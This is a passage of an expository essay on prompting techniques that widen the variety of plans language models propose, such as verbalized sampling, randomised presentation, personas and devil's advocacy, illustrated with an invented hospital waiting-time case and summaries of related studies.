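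Draft-then-revise prompting separates finding ideas from writing them up. In the hospital case, the managers might first ask the model for ten one-sentence plans. They would then ask it to group the plans that shorten waits in the same way and replace all but one in each group. Finally, the model would write out the resulting plans in full, preferably one per reply.

This order of work avoids some of the problems with long lists, because ten sentences are quick to compare and the model doesn't have to fit ten complete plans into one answer. The comparison is the weak point, since a model that gives one plan five names may also count them as five plans. The managers can reduce that risk by supplying their own categories, such as ward beds or staff hours, and checking the sentences themselves. They can also give each draft to a different persona.

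### The typicality-bias explanation

Verbalized sampling is a list request with one addition, a stated probability for each answer. Its inventors, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, base it on an account of how typicality bias, the preference of human raters for familiar text, narrows a model's answers. They write the reward for an answer as:

reward = u + α × log π₀(answer)

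Here u is the answer's true usefulness, and π₀(answer) is the probability the model assigned to the answer before preference training, which serves as a proxy for familiarity. α measures the strength of the bias. If α is 0, raters judge usefulness alone.

With this reward, the earlier formula for the trained model's probabilities, π₀ × exp(reward/β), becomes:

new probability ∝ π₀^γ × exp(u/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

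The exponent γ is larger than 1 whenever raters have any typicality bias. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 widens the gaps between them, so familiar answers become more likely even if every answer is equally useful. A weaker penalty for moving away from the earlier model (a smaller β) strengthens this effect.

Suppose three kinds of hospital plan are equally useful, and before preference training the model drafts triage plans 60% of the time, ward plans 30% and clinic plans 10%. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.3, γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities after training: 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4%. The chance that five drafts are all triage plans rises from 8% to 54%.

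The bias also makes it harder for a better plan to catch up in probability. Without the bias, the clinic plan would have to be 0.54 more useful than the triage plan to be equally likely. With γ at 3, it has to be 1.61 more useful.

In this model, a temperature of 3 would exactly undo the sharpening if it applied to whole plans. But the software applies the temperature to one token at a time, which causes problems when it samples unlikely tokens from the tail of the distribution.

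To check whether raters have the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a set of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with two base models and estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65, both clearly above zero.

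This is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but weaker evidence that the preference is a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and the more typical one may be more helpful. The estimates also use the log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of a whole answer, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

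Typicality bias can't be the whole explanation either, because Olmo 3 lost much of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, before preference training had begun.

### How verbalized sampling works

According to Zhang and colleagues, a model with mode collapse gives its most typical response, but what counts as typical depends on the request. When asked for a joke about coffee, the model gives the most familiar one. When asked for five jokes, it gives an ordinary list of jokes. When asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it should give a set that resembles the range of jokes in the pre-training data.

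The standard prompt asks for five responses, each with a text and a numerical probability, and tells the model to sample at random from the full distribution. Another version asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10. The hospital's managers would ask for five plans to shorten waits, each with a probability, and could use the second version to discourage the usual triage plan. The model writes these numbers as part of its text. They are not the probabilities it computes for its tokens, or the chances that the plans will work.

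To test whether the stated probabilities were meaningful, the researchers asked for the names of US states and compared the results with how often each state appears in a large pre-training collection. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote were close to those frequencies, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12. Direct requests mostly produced a few states, such as California and Texas. But the result may not carry over to hospital plans, because every model can list the 50 states and nobody has a list of all possible plans.

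In creative writing, answers from verbalized sampling were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as answers from direct requests, by an embedding measure. The method also raised human evaluation scores by 25.7% and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Larger models tended to gain more than smaller ones. Lowering the probability limit in the prompt increased diversity further, so users of closed models can adjust diversity even when they can't change the temperature.

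Part of the gain probably comes from asking for a list. Liu and colleagues found that asking for all possible answers, without probabilities, raised average coverage to 1.8 times that of asking for one. Zhang and colleagues used a different measure, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other. They did, however, compare verbalized sampling with plain lists and with repeated requests in one conversation, keeping the total number of answers equal, and it produced more variety in poems, stories and jokes. The stated probabilities therefore seem to help in creative writing, but by less than the full reported gain.

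### Shuffling the problem instead

Hou and Tang found a different source of repetition, the order in which a model works through a problem. The models they tested behaved as if they tried possibilities in a fixed order and reported the first complete solution. On new puzzles, a search that starts with the item that has the fewest possible values predicted 42% to 48% of the three main models' answers, compared with 11% to 16% for a search that takes the items in order of name. When they reversed the order in which the prompt listed the values, many answers changed to the solution that the same search would now reach first.

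When an extra fact ruled out every solution except one that the models rarely chose, the three main models found it between 95% and 100% of the time. The extra fact makes the puzzle easier, but the result still supports the view that models can produce many of the answers they seldom give.

This suggests a technique called randomised presentation. Before each run, a program shuffles the facts and randomly swaps the labels of the values. The model solves the shuffled puzzle, and the program translates its answer back into the original labels. The problem stays the same, but a model that always searches the same way reaches different solutions.

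Randomised presentation raised breadth by 28 to 43 points in all six models, with little or no loss of validity. On puzzles with six solutions, the effective number of solutions Qwen3-1.7B used rose from 2.5 to 4.6, while its share of valid answers fell from 98.4% to 97.0%. Telling models to choose a solution at random changed breadth by only −3 to +2 points, possibly because the instruction doesn't change the order of the problem.

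The researchers also compared randomised presentation with verbalized sampling. On the value puzzles, randomised presentation added 23 to 25 points more breadth in each of the three main models, while verbalized sampling on its own added only about 4 to 13. On the logic puzzles, randomised presentation was clearly better for two models, but the difference was uncertain for two others. The logic-puzzle comparison is also less secure because the program that read the answers made more mistakes with verbalized sampling.

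Hou and Tang's test does not show which technique is better for producing a set of options. They kept only one of the five answers in each reply, drawing it according to the stated probabilities, and measured variety across separate replies. That is the right test if many users each receive one answer. Hospital managers would read all five plans in a reply, so they would also benefit from the differences within it, which the test did not measure.

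Shuffling the text had mixed results across three planning tasks. It broadened the answers of all three models that could handle trip planning, and of four out of six models in a task about colouring the points of a network, without making too many answers invalid. It did not broaden any of the six models' answers in calendar scheduling. Most of them favoured the earliest possible meeting, which is the same whatever order the prompt lists people's appointments in. Listing the possible times in random order did broaden the answers, but four of the six models then made too many errors.

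If the model favours triage for the hospital because the managers' brief always starts with the queue at the front door, shuffling the brief's sections may produce other plans. If it favours triage because most published advice does, shuffling will probably achieve as little as it did with calendars.

In that case the managers could specify the order of search themselves. On the puzzles, Hou and Tang wrote a random order into each prompt and told the model to keep the first choice that led to a complete solution. This raised breadth by 26 to 49 points on the value puzzles and by 11 to 44 on the logic puzzles. In one run of the hospital prompt, the managers could tell the model to consider ward beds first, then staff hours, arrivals and triage, and to build its plan around the first that could plausibly meet the target. They would use another order in the next run. Puzzles have a handful of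 solutions that a program can check, so the method may work less well on open-ended plans, where almost any first idea can pass as workable.

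## Giving planners different personas or perspectives

The techniques so far start the model from the same point of view in every run, but managers can also give each run a different one. There are three separate devices for doing this, and each should change a different part of the plan. People often call any such prompt a "persona."

A persona prompt describes the person who is supposed to be writing the plan. In the invented hospital case, it might read: "You are a nurse who has worked nights in this emergency department for eleven years. Draft a plan to cut waiting times." The plan should then start from different problems than usual, such as patients who wait until morning for a scan. But the prompt doesn't say how the plan should differ, so the model may write the usual triage plan in a nurse's voice.

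A perspective gives the planner a profession's method or a stakeholder's interests without describing a person. For example, a prompt based on a profession's method might be "Draft a plan to cut waiting times as a queueing analyst would. Compare arrivals with staffing hour by hour, find the step with the longest queue, and change that step first." This should change how the model picks its actions. A prompt based on the ward staff's interests would instead change what counts as a drawback, so a planner proposing faster admissions would have to specify who looks after the extra patients.

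Changing the premise means giving the planner a different assumption about the world, for example: "Assume that sorting at the door already works as well as it can, and that the delay comes from patients waiting for a bed upstairs. Draft a plan to cut waiting times." This should change how the plan tries to cut waiting times, because another triage plan would plainly fail to answer the prompt. However, someone has to think of the premise, and the managers would have to check it against their bed records before choosing the plan.

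Most of the research is on personas, and its results conflict. Personas can make a model's ideas as varied as a human crowd's, but in other tasks they barely change the model's decisions.

### Personas in the fitness-product experiments

Deng and colleagues also tested personas with their fitness-product task, which supplied a human baseline earlier. They added two sets of 99 sessions to the 99 people and 99 default GPT-4o sessions. Each session in the first set took the persona of a well-known fitness innovator, such as the founder of CrossFit, and each session in the second took the persona of an ordinary person. Every person and session proposed ten products, one at a time.

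The researchers compiled the list of innovators with ChatGPT's help. They drew the ordinary people at random from Persona Hub, a large public collection of invented people, most described in a single sentence. These included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, a veterinary technician and an award-winning ink chemist.

The main result is the number of distinct category combinations covered, out of 810 possible. The people covered 208 and the default sessions 89. Sessions with ordinary personas also covered 208, closing the whole gap, while sessions with innovators covered 164, closing 63% of it. In groups of ten, ordinary personas closed 91% of the gap and innovators 55%. Raising the temperature to 1.5 on the same task added only eight combinations, and at 2.0 the answers were often garbled.

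Deng and colleagues expected personas of ordinary people to do better than those of famous innovators. They argue that texts often mention famous innovators together, so their names lead the model to similar ideas. That may be right, but nearly all the innovators also had ties to the fitness business, while the ordinary people had a wide range of occupations. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of fame from that of a narrow range of occupations.

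### Separate starting points and fixation

Deng and colleagues explain their results by two mechanisms, the first of which they call knowledge partitioning. Each person knows a small, unusual part of all knowledge, so people start from different places. In their example, a birdwatcher might propose a hiking app that follows seasonal migration. A language model pools what it learns from millions of people's writing into one set of probabilities, so every session starts from the same place unless a persona changes it. The first ideas from ten sessions with ordinary personas covered 9.5 combinations on average, compared with 9.0 for ten people and 6.0 for the default.

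The second mechanism is fixation, in which early ideas constrain later ones. After an idea for a smart device that tracks progress, for example, the next idea is more likely to include sensors and an app. The researchers measured fixation by counting the new categories that each further idea added. With ordinary personas, each further idea added only 0.88 new categories, compared with about 1.02 for people and default sessions, perhaps because the persona description stays in the context and keeps ideas close to the same person's concerns. So these personas made sessions differ more from each other but made the ideas within each session more alike.

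A second experiment added draft-then-revise prompting. GPT-4o wrote ten short titles, made them bolder and more different from each other, then expanded each into a sentence. People followed a similar procedure, and 83 gave usable answers, so the researchers cut the other groups to 83 as well. The table gives the number of distinct combinations.

| Group of 83 | One idea at a time | Draft-then-revise |
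|---|---|---|
| People | 196 | 184 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 85 | 152 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 190 | 240 |

The two techniques together outperformed the human group by 22%. The researchers' explanation is that personas varied the starting points, while draft-then-revise counteracted the fixation that personas cause. Consistent with this, the rate of new categories in persona sessions rose from 0.88 to 1.07 per idea, just above the human rate. People gained nothing from revising, possibly because they find it hard to drop a line of thought when told to.

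Revision seems to account for only part of the gain. When GPT-4o revised finished ideas that it had written one at a time, the total rose to 103 without personas and 203 with them, about a quarter of the full gain in each case. Most of the gain therefore probably came from sketching all ten ideas as short titles before adding detail. The persona version of the prompt also told the model to think about what the person would value, which may have helped too.

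Deng and colleagues did not measure the quality of the ideas, so an impractical product counted as much as a practical one if it fell into a new combination. This matters little for a list of fitness products, but an ink chemist's plan for an emergency department could be original and unworkable.

The result on first ideas is the most useful for the hospital. If five personas each draft one plan in a separate session, every plan is a first idea, so fixation can't narrow later ones. Managers who want several plans from each persona have more reason to start with short titles.

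### The same test on newer models

Deng and colleagues repeated both experiments on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the same personas. The table shows the number of distinct combinations among up to 990 ideas per condition. The human figure is still 208.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 89 | 68 | 63 |
| Draft-then-revise | 162 | 144 | 135 |
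| Famous innovators | 164 | 172 | 196 |
| Ordinary people | 208 | 198 | 215 |
| Ordinary people, draft-then-revise | 264 | 263 | 274 |

By default, both newer models produced less variety than GPT-4o. GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas were much more alike across sessions, as the earlier figures showed. Gemini's first ideas were slightly more varied than GPT-4o's (9.1 categories across ten sessions, against 8.7), but its sessions then narrowed faster, adding 0.90 new categories per idea.

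With ordinary personas, the first ideas from GPT-5.6 Sol covered 13.1 categories and those from Gemini covered 14.1, close to the human level of 14.3. The advantage of ordinary people over innovators fell from 44 combinations on GPT-4o to 26 on GPT-5.6 Sol and 19 on Gemini. Stronger models may follow any persona more closely, which would make the choice between famous and ordinary people matter less.

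Some evidence also suggests that the variety survives when people build on the AI's ideas. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* (2026) used ten personas to generate 300 story plots and gave some writers access to them. Those writers' stories were about as diverse as stories written without AI. Earlier research had found that AI plots made writers' stories more alike.

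### Persona collapse

Personas do worse when the model has to make a judgement or choose among a few options than when it has more freedom, as in proposing a product. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) uses the term persona collapse for a model behaving in much the same way under many different personas. Mode collapse, by contrast, is a lack of variety in a model's answers to a single request. Extra training aimed specifically at personas did not undo persona collapse in the models studied.

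*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) had a model choose one option in a scenario separately for each of a set of detailed characters. The choices collapsed onto a single option in 85% of cases. The collapse was most severe when one answer looked like the only rational one, but it also happened with matters of taste such as food. Managers who ask twenty personas to vote on five plans may therefore get the same vote from all twenty. Asking personas to draft plans leaves more room for difference, but the drafts may also converge if better triage looks obviously correct.

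Describing personas in more detail can make them less distinct inside the model, as Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*. They asked models a fixed set of questions under many personas, recorded the models' internal numbers as they answered, and calculated the average distance between personas. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the distance fell from 14.38 when the descriptions gave only age and gender to 5.90 in the richest descriptions, which added details such as education, decision style and background. This was a drop of about 59%, compared with roughly 35% in the model's base version, so post-training seems to strengthen the effect. Neither the length of the descriptions nor their exact wording explained it.

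Bhattacharyya and colleagues also checked whether personas preserve real disagreements. They took pairs of social groups whose members had answered differently on politics, moral dilemmas or the appeal of websites, and compared the distance between each pair's answers with the distance between the model's answers when it was given those groups' personas. If the model had preserved the disagreements, the two distances would have had a strong positive correlation, but the correlations ranged from about −0.37 to 0.30.

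These results seem to contradict the fitness experiments, especially for personas from Persona Hub, the collection that supplied Deng's ordinary people. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that the model's internal states differed much less between these personas than between plain age-and-gender ones. Yet personas from the same collection matched a human crowd in the range of products they produced. The distance between a model's internal states is probably a poor guide to how varied its ideas will be. The hospital also doesn't need personas to do the harder task of reproducing real groups' opinions, because a persona can lead a planner to consider the wards without resembling any real nurse.

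A finding about probability judgments is more worrying for planners. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked people and eight reasoning models how likely one statement was, given another, such as how likely it was that traffic was worse than usual, given an accident on the highway. At least 25 people judged each of 210 such pairs, and each model judged every pair 30 times. The models' answers almost never varied as much as the people's. In a follow-up with 30 of the pairs, personas had little effect, and the models' answers still varied less than the people's.

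A hospital plan depends on many estimates of probability, such as how likely earlier discharges are to shorten the queue. If planners given the personas of a night nurse and a finance director make nearly the same estimates, they will probably recommend the same way of reaching the goal but give different reasons. Changing a premise in the prompt avoids this problem because the prompt then sets the probability.

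However, professional roles can strongly affect choices. In a simulation of clinical-trial screening in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), the association between reviewers' professions and their priorities was 0.928 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Without the persona descriptions, it fell to 0.063. The high figure suggests that the model gave almost everyone in a profession the same priority. That would be a caricature of real reviewers, but it could still help make planners differ.

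### Personas that change decisions

Games make it easier to separate a model's decisions from its wording, because researchers can record only its moves. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) built a game of world conquest similar to Risk for *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* They had a model rate 175,000 persona descriptions from Persona Hub on traits such as strategic thinking, and picked 50 with widely different ratings. In each tournament, the 50 personas played 1,225 two-player games.

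Before play, the model set a priority for each of several dozen rules, such as attacking only with at least twice the defender's units, and a program then drew moves at random according to those priorities. Licato and colleagues compared two ways of turning a persona into priorities. In the direct method, the model read the persona and the rules and set the priorities itself. In the questionnaire method, the model responded in character to statements, such as one about preferring to expand into less contested regions, without seeing the rules, and the program converted its responses into priorities.

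With the questionnaire, personas changed play in ways that fit their descriptions. For GPT-4o, the correlation between a persona's rating for strategic thinking and its results was 0.49 in one tournament and 0.40 in another. A geopolitical strategist came first and a giggling child came last, although a person afraid of throwing things away finished fifth. With the direct method, the correlations were only 0.08 and 0.05.

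Licato and colleagues conclude that merely asking a model to act like someone may not be enough to change its decisions. But rankings from their two direct-method tournaments agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.52), better than those from the questionnaire method (0.28). This suggests that the direct personas did play differently from each other in a consistent way, although the differences had little to do with the descriptions. That mismatch is less of a problem for an option set, since managers need different plans more than they need personas that match their descriptions. It does make it hard to predict which persona will produce which plan.

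*LUDOBENCH* (2026) also found weak and unpredictable effects in the board game Ludo. An instruction to play greedily worked best, probably because it included a concrete goal, advancing towards home, while "be aggressive" describes only a style. Some instructions backfired. When told to play safely, Anthropic's Haiku model captured pieces in 88% of situations where it could choose between a capture and a safe move, up from 66% without the instruction.

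Game priorities stay fixed once play begins, but a plan may have to respond to new information. *THEATRON* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated trading. On each of 102 days, four models received the price and news for Apple or Tesla, along with the result of their last decision, and chose to buy, hold or sell. Each model traded under three investor personas: overconfident, loss-averse and herd-following. The researchers ran every combination five times and added runs with no persona.

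When the personas came without examples or reasoning instructions, the models' actions differed significantly from the no-persona runs in all 24 comparisons. To see whether the personas also differed from each other, Wang and colleagues used a ratio:

average distance between runs with different personas / average distance between runs with the same persona

For this ratio, the distance between two runs is the share of days on which their actions differ. A ratio of 1 would mean that changing the persona makes no more difference than running the same persona again. The ratio was above 2 for every model, stock and prompt style in the main experiment.

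However, a model can get a high ratio by mechanically repeating one action. As an overconfident investor in Tesla, Gemini 2.5 Flash bought on all 102 days in all five runs, whatever the news. GPT-5.4-mini had the opposite problem, as its overconfident runs varied widely, with a standard deviation in final return of 15 percentage points for Apple and 22 for Tesla. The loss-averse persona should have made models hold more often after a loss than after a gain, but none of these effects was statistically significant. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably solve either problem.

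These failures matter less when planning for a hospital than when simulating investors. A planner that always proposes adding ward beds is useful if another always proposes a new rota, and erratic variation between runs may even add options. The danger is that a planner with a fixed habit will propose more beds even when the records show that the wards have plenty of room.

### Details that have nothing to do with the task

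A persona can also make a planner less accurate. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Some prompts gave the model a relevant speciality, such as mathematics for a mathematics problem, while others gave it only a name or a favourite colour.

Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model. Irrelevant persona details, such as a name or colour, changed accuracy significantly in 14% to 59% of tasks, mostly for the worse, and the largest drop was almost 30 percentage points. These figures overstate the usual damage because they are based on the worst result among twelve names or six colours for each task. The models also date from 2024, and all the tasks had one correct answer. But larger models in the study were no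 more robust than smaller ones, and a planner's name adds nothing useful to a hospital plan.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried having the model answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character. In the largest models this reduced the harm from irrelevant persona details, but it also weakened the effects of relevant ones, probably because the first answer anchored the revision. This is a reason to include the persona in the prompt when the model first drafts the triage plan, rather than giving the finished plan to five personas to revise.

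### Choosing personas for a set of plans

Deng and colleagues propose testing a persona by whether it leads a session to ideas that the other sessions don't reach. They suggest judging a set of personas by the variety of first ideas it produces, rather than by how elaborate or realistic each persona is.

The hospital's managers could try this with little effort by writing a dozen one-line personas, including a bed manager, a paramedic, a local doctor and the daughter of a frail patient, and asking each for a one-sentence plan in a separate session. They would then group the plans by the part of the problem they address and keep one persona for each part. If ten of the twelve plans concern triage, adding detail to the personas is unlikely to help, and the managers would do better to have each planner assume a different bottleneck.

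Persona descriptions should be short and give a goal. "A bed manager who must free twenty beds before noon" is likely to change the plan more than "a bold and unconventional bed manager". Connecting the persona to the situation also helps. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), simulated users decided whether to give false information, with or without a link to a policy. Personas based on general views about security and privacy gave false information almost every time in both conditions. When the personas included the scenario, 100 out of 100 did so without the link but only 21 out of 100 with it, close to the published result for real people. However, too much context made the simulated users' attitudes more alike in the same study.

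The managers could also adapt the questionnaire from the conquest game. Before drafting, the model would answer a few questions in character, such as whether it would spend the next pound at the front door or on the wards, and whether it would accept longer waits for minor injuries. The managers would then put the answers into the drafting prompt as priorities. The game results suggest that this would make the plan follow the persona more closely, though results from a game with fixed rules may not carry over to a hospital.

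### Telling a new plan from a new voice

Persona prompts readily change a plan's style, so the drafts will look more different than they are. A plan written as a nurse may open with a crowded corridor at four in the morning, and one written as a finance director may open with the cost of agency staff, but both may propose putting a senior nurse at the door.

To compare the plans apart from their style, the managers can again reduce each draft to a list of actions, using the same name for the same action in every list. They should also record where the delay arises, according to the plan, and who would do the extra work. Someone who doesn't know which persona wrote which plan then sorts the lists into categories. If the nurse's and the director's plans end up in the same category, the personas have changed only the style.

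The ratio from the trading study shows whether a persona adds anything beyond another run of the same prompt. Suppose the nurse and the director each draft three plans, and the managers compare the actions, using matching names. If, on average, plans by different personas are 0.60 apart and plans by the same persona are 0.55 apart, the ratio is about 1.1, and running one prompt six times would have done nearly as well. If plans by the same persona are instead only 0.20 apart, the ratio is 3. The managers still have to look at which actions differ, because a nurse who always adds a staff rest room would raise the ratio without changing how patients move through the department.

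As a last check, the managers could change a fact, for example by telling the bed manager persona that a third of the ward beds are empty, and ask for a new plan. If the new plan still depends on earlier discharges, the persona is giving a stock answer, and the original plan is weak evidence that the wards are the problem.

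## Assigning a planner to oppose the leading plan

A planner with a persona can still propose the same plan as everyone else. Managers can prevent this by telling one planner to oppose the plan they currently favour. There are two established ways to do this.

In devil's advocacy, the opponent attacks the leading plan. In dialectical inquiry, the opponent reverses the plan's assumptions and drafts a rival plan that would make sense if the reversed assumptions were true. A Macmillan textbook describes this as the difference between counterarguments and countersolutions. Richard Cosier, who compared the methods in several experiments, also considers it a fundamental difference that dialectical inquiry requires an alternative course of action. This matters a great deal for an option set, because managers end up with two plans after dialectical inquiry but only one, perhaps improved, after devil's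 advocacy.

### The two procedures

In devil's advocacy, one planner writes out its plan, the assumptions behind it and the facts it relies on. A second planner, the opponent, looks for errors and explains why the plan might fail, but doesn't propose an alternative. The first planner revises the plan, and the exchange continues until the opponent runs out of serious objections or the managers stop it.

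Dialectical inquiry starts from a list of the leading plan's assumptions. The opponent replaces the important ones with plausible opposites, then drafts a plan from those opposites and the data used for the leading plan. The two sides then argue about which assumptions are true. In the classic version for human groups, the members agree on the assumptions that survive the debate and write one recommendation. Managers who want several options can skip that last step and keep both plans.

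Suppose the managers of the invented hospital favour Rapid Front-Door Assessment, with its fast lane, screen and senior nurse at the door. A devil's advocate might object that nobody takes over the senior nurse's current patients, and that the fast lane helps people with sprained ankles, who may not be the ones waiting longest. It might add that if the wards are full, patients who are assessed sooner will just wait in the corridor instead. The planner then adds cover for the nurse, a target for seriously ill patients and a morning phone call to the wards, which improves the plan but leaves it a triage plan.

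Dialectical inquiry gives the managers something else to choose:

| Assumption behind the triage plan | Reversed assumption | Rival plan |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the delay comes before assessment | Most of the delay comes after the decision to admit | Discharge ward patients before noon |
| Staff hours match arrivals | Too few staff work at the busiest hours | Change the rota |
| Most patients need an emergency department | Local doctors could treat many of them | Open an evening clinic |
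| Patients want to see the current wait | Patients ignore the screen | The same plan without a screen |

The first three reversals each lead to a different way of shortening waits, but the last changes only a detail. The managers should therefore ask the opponent to reverse the assumptions that would do the most damage if false. They can also use the table to decide what to check. If their records show that patients wait 20 minutes for assessment and four hours for a bed, the case for the ward plan is stronger.

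The planner that drafts the rival plan should work in a new session containing only the managers' brief and the reversed assumption, because a model may repeat a plan that is still in the conversation, as Hou and Tang found with their puzzles.

### Experiments with human groups

The best-known comparison of these methods is a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan. Groups of four analysed a business case using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus, in which members discuss the case until they agree. Judges rated each group's assumptions and recommendations. Groups using either form of opposition scored higher than consensus groups on both, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. However, members of consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together.

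Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using either form of opposition produced better work than their average member did alone, but consensus groups did not. Opposition seems to work by helping a group use what its members already know. That is less promising for two planners that run on the same model, since both draw on the same knowledge.

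Later experiments have had conflicting results on whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions than the dialectical inquiry groups but took longer to write their plans.

*The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) repeated the 1986 design with a business game in place of the case. Sixteen groups of students and eight groups of managers took part, which left only four student groups and two manager groups per method. Dialectical inquiry led to the highest spending on factories and research. Chanin and Simko took this as a sign of long-term planning, but high spending doesn't prove that a plan is good. Participants preferred both forms of opposition to consensus,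 the reverse of the 1986 result.

*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019), a review of 52 studies, found that field studies, mostly of practising managers, support dialectical inquiry, while experiments, mostly on students with no leader, favour devil's advocacy. The research gives managers a reason to prefer some opposition to none, but it doesn't show which kind leads to better decisions. It also evaluates the group's final decision, so it provides little evidence about the variety of the options. Managers who need a second plan have a reason to use dialectical inquiry, since it produces one, whichever method leads to better decisions.

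### Assigned and sincere dissent

The opponents in these experiments followed a procedure regardless of what they believed. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues asked whether a sincere dissenter has a different effect.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the design of one such experiment. Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments attributed to other people, which the researchers had written in advance. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. In one condition a third person, B, agreed too. In the others, B argued for high compensation, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mainly led them to think of more support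 for the view they already held.

Participants in that experiment were not told what the devil's advocate really believed. In a 2001 follow-up, Nemeth and her colleagues compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one agreed with the assigned position and another disagreed with it, but they did not know what the third believed. The sincere dissenter did better than all three on the quantity and quality of the solutions that participants produced.

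A devil's advocate had less effect even when people knew that the advocate believed the argument, which suggests that the assigned role itself weakens the challenge. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2002 with three-person groups of employees and managers. Groups whose members really disagreed looked for less one-sided information, and a devil's advocate helped less than real disagreement did.

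### Models that oppose people

Researchers have since given the opposing role to language models. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain in a human group. In the study, 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the groups had to pool what they knew. In two thirds of the groups, a model that did not know the right answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement came too quickly. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of the groups without the model.

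The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from devil's advocacy, because the model gave all three kinds of help. The groups also had the information they needed already, whereas two planners running on the same model have no private information to pool unless the managers give them different records, such as the ward's bed logs and the front door's arrival times.

Models have had less effect on decisions where the group has a hierarchy. For *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Kim and colleagues formed 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" whose bonus seemed to depend on the seniors. GPT-4o posted a counterargument about every eight messages. Satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale, but participants did not feel significantly safer about speaking up.

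*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 24 groups. These probably include the earlier 12, because the juniors' safety scores with the model match to two decimal places. Counterarguments again made juniors more satisfied but left decisions largely unchanged. Across the whole study, about 80% of decisions followed the seniors' preferences.

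In another version, the junior could privately send an objection to the model, which posted it as its own. Juniors then felt less safe than they did with no AI (3.17 versus 4.25). Some had watched the seniors dismiss their ideas, and one senior admitted to ignoring the messages because they came from an AI.

In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) tested opposition to plans rather than to choices. They asked 45 design students to improve a website where residents report problems such as potholes. After the students wrote a first draft, some reflected alone, some worked through written questions about conflicts between stakeholders, and some received eight objections from an agent designed to be adversarial.

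Students who faced the agent edited 1.9 of their ideas on average, compared with 0.5 for those who reflected alone. They also added fewer new ideas, 1.3 compared with 2.1, but this difference could be due to chance. No group reported much change in how it saw the design's goal. These results are what we would expect from the distinction between the two methods, since the agent criticised the students' proposals without drafting rivals.

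### Models that oppose models

If the planners are models too, an opponent can correct mistakes or introduce new ones. *Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studied teams of models that discuss a medical question before answering. In two existing systems, the models settled on an answer without real discussion for 61% to 89% of the hard questions in two test sets. The researchers added a dissenter, the Catfish Agent, which looks for weak reasoning and objects more forcefully when the others agree too readily. This rate then fell to 17% in one test set and 11% in the other.

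With GPT-4o in every role, the dissenter raised accuracy on hard medical exam questions from 36% to 50%. A dissenter that did not adjust its tone raised it to 45%. So a dissenter can help even when it runs on the same model as the agents it opposes. But some of the gain may come from extra work on each question, because AFlow, an automated search for better ways to organise a model's work, scored 48% without an assigned dissenter.

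Opposition worked less well in *MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system based on peer review. One model writes an answer, other models review it separately, and a meta-reviewer decides whether the first model must revise it. In one variant, the researchers gave the reviewers conservative or aggressive personas. The conservative reviewer needed two independent checks before it could call an answer wrong. The aggressive reviewer had to favor a verdict of "wrong" if any step lacked support, and to list at least two weaknesses even in a correct answer.

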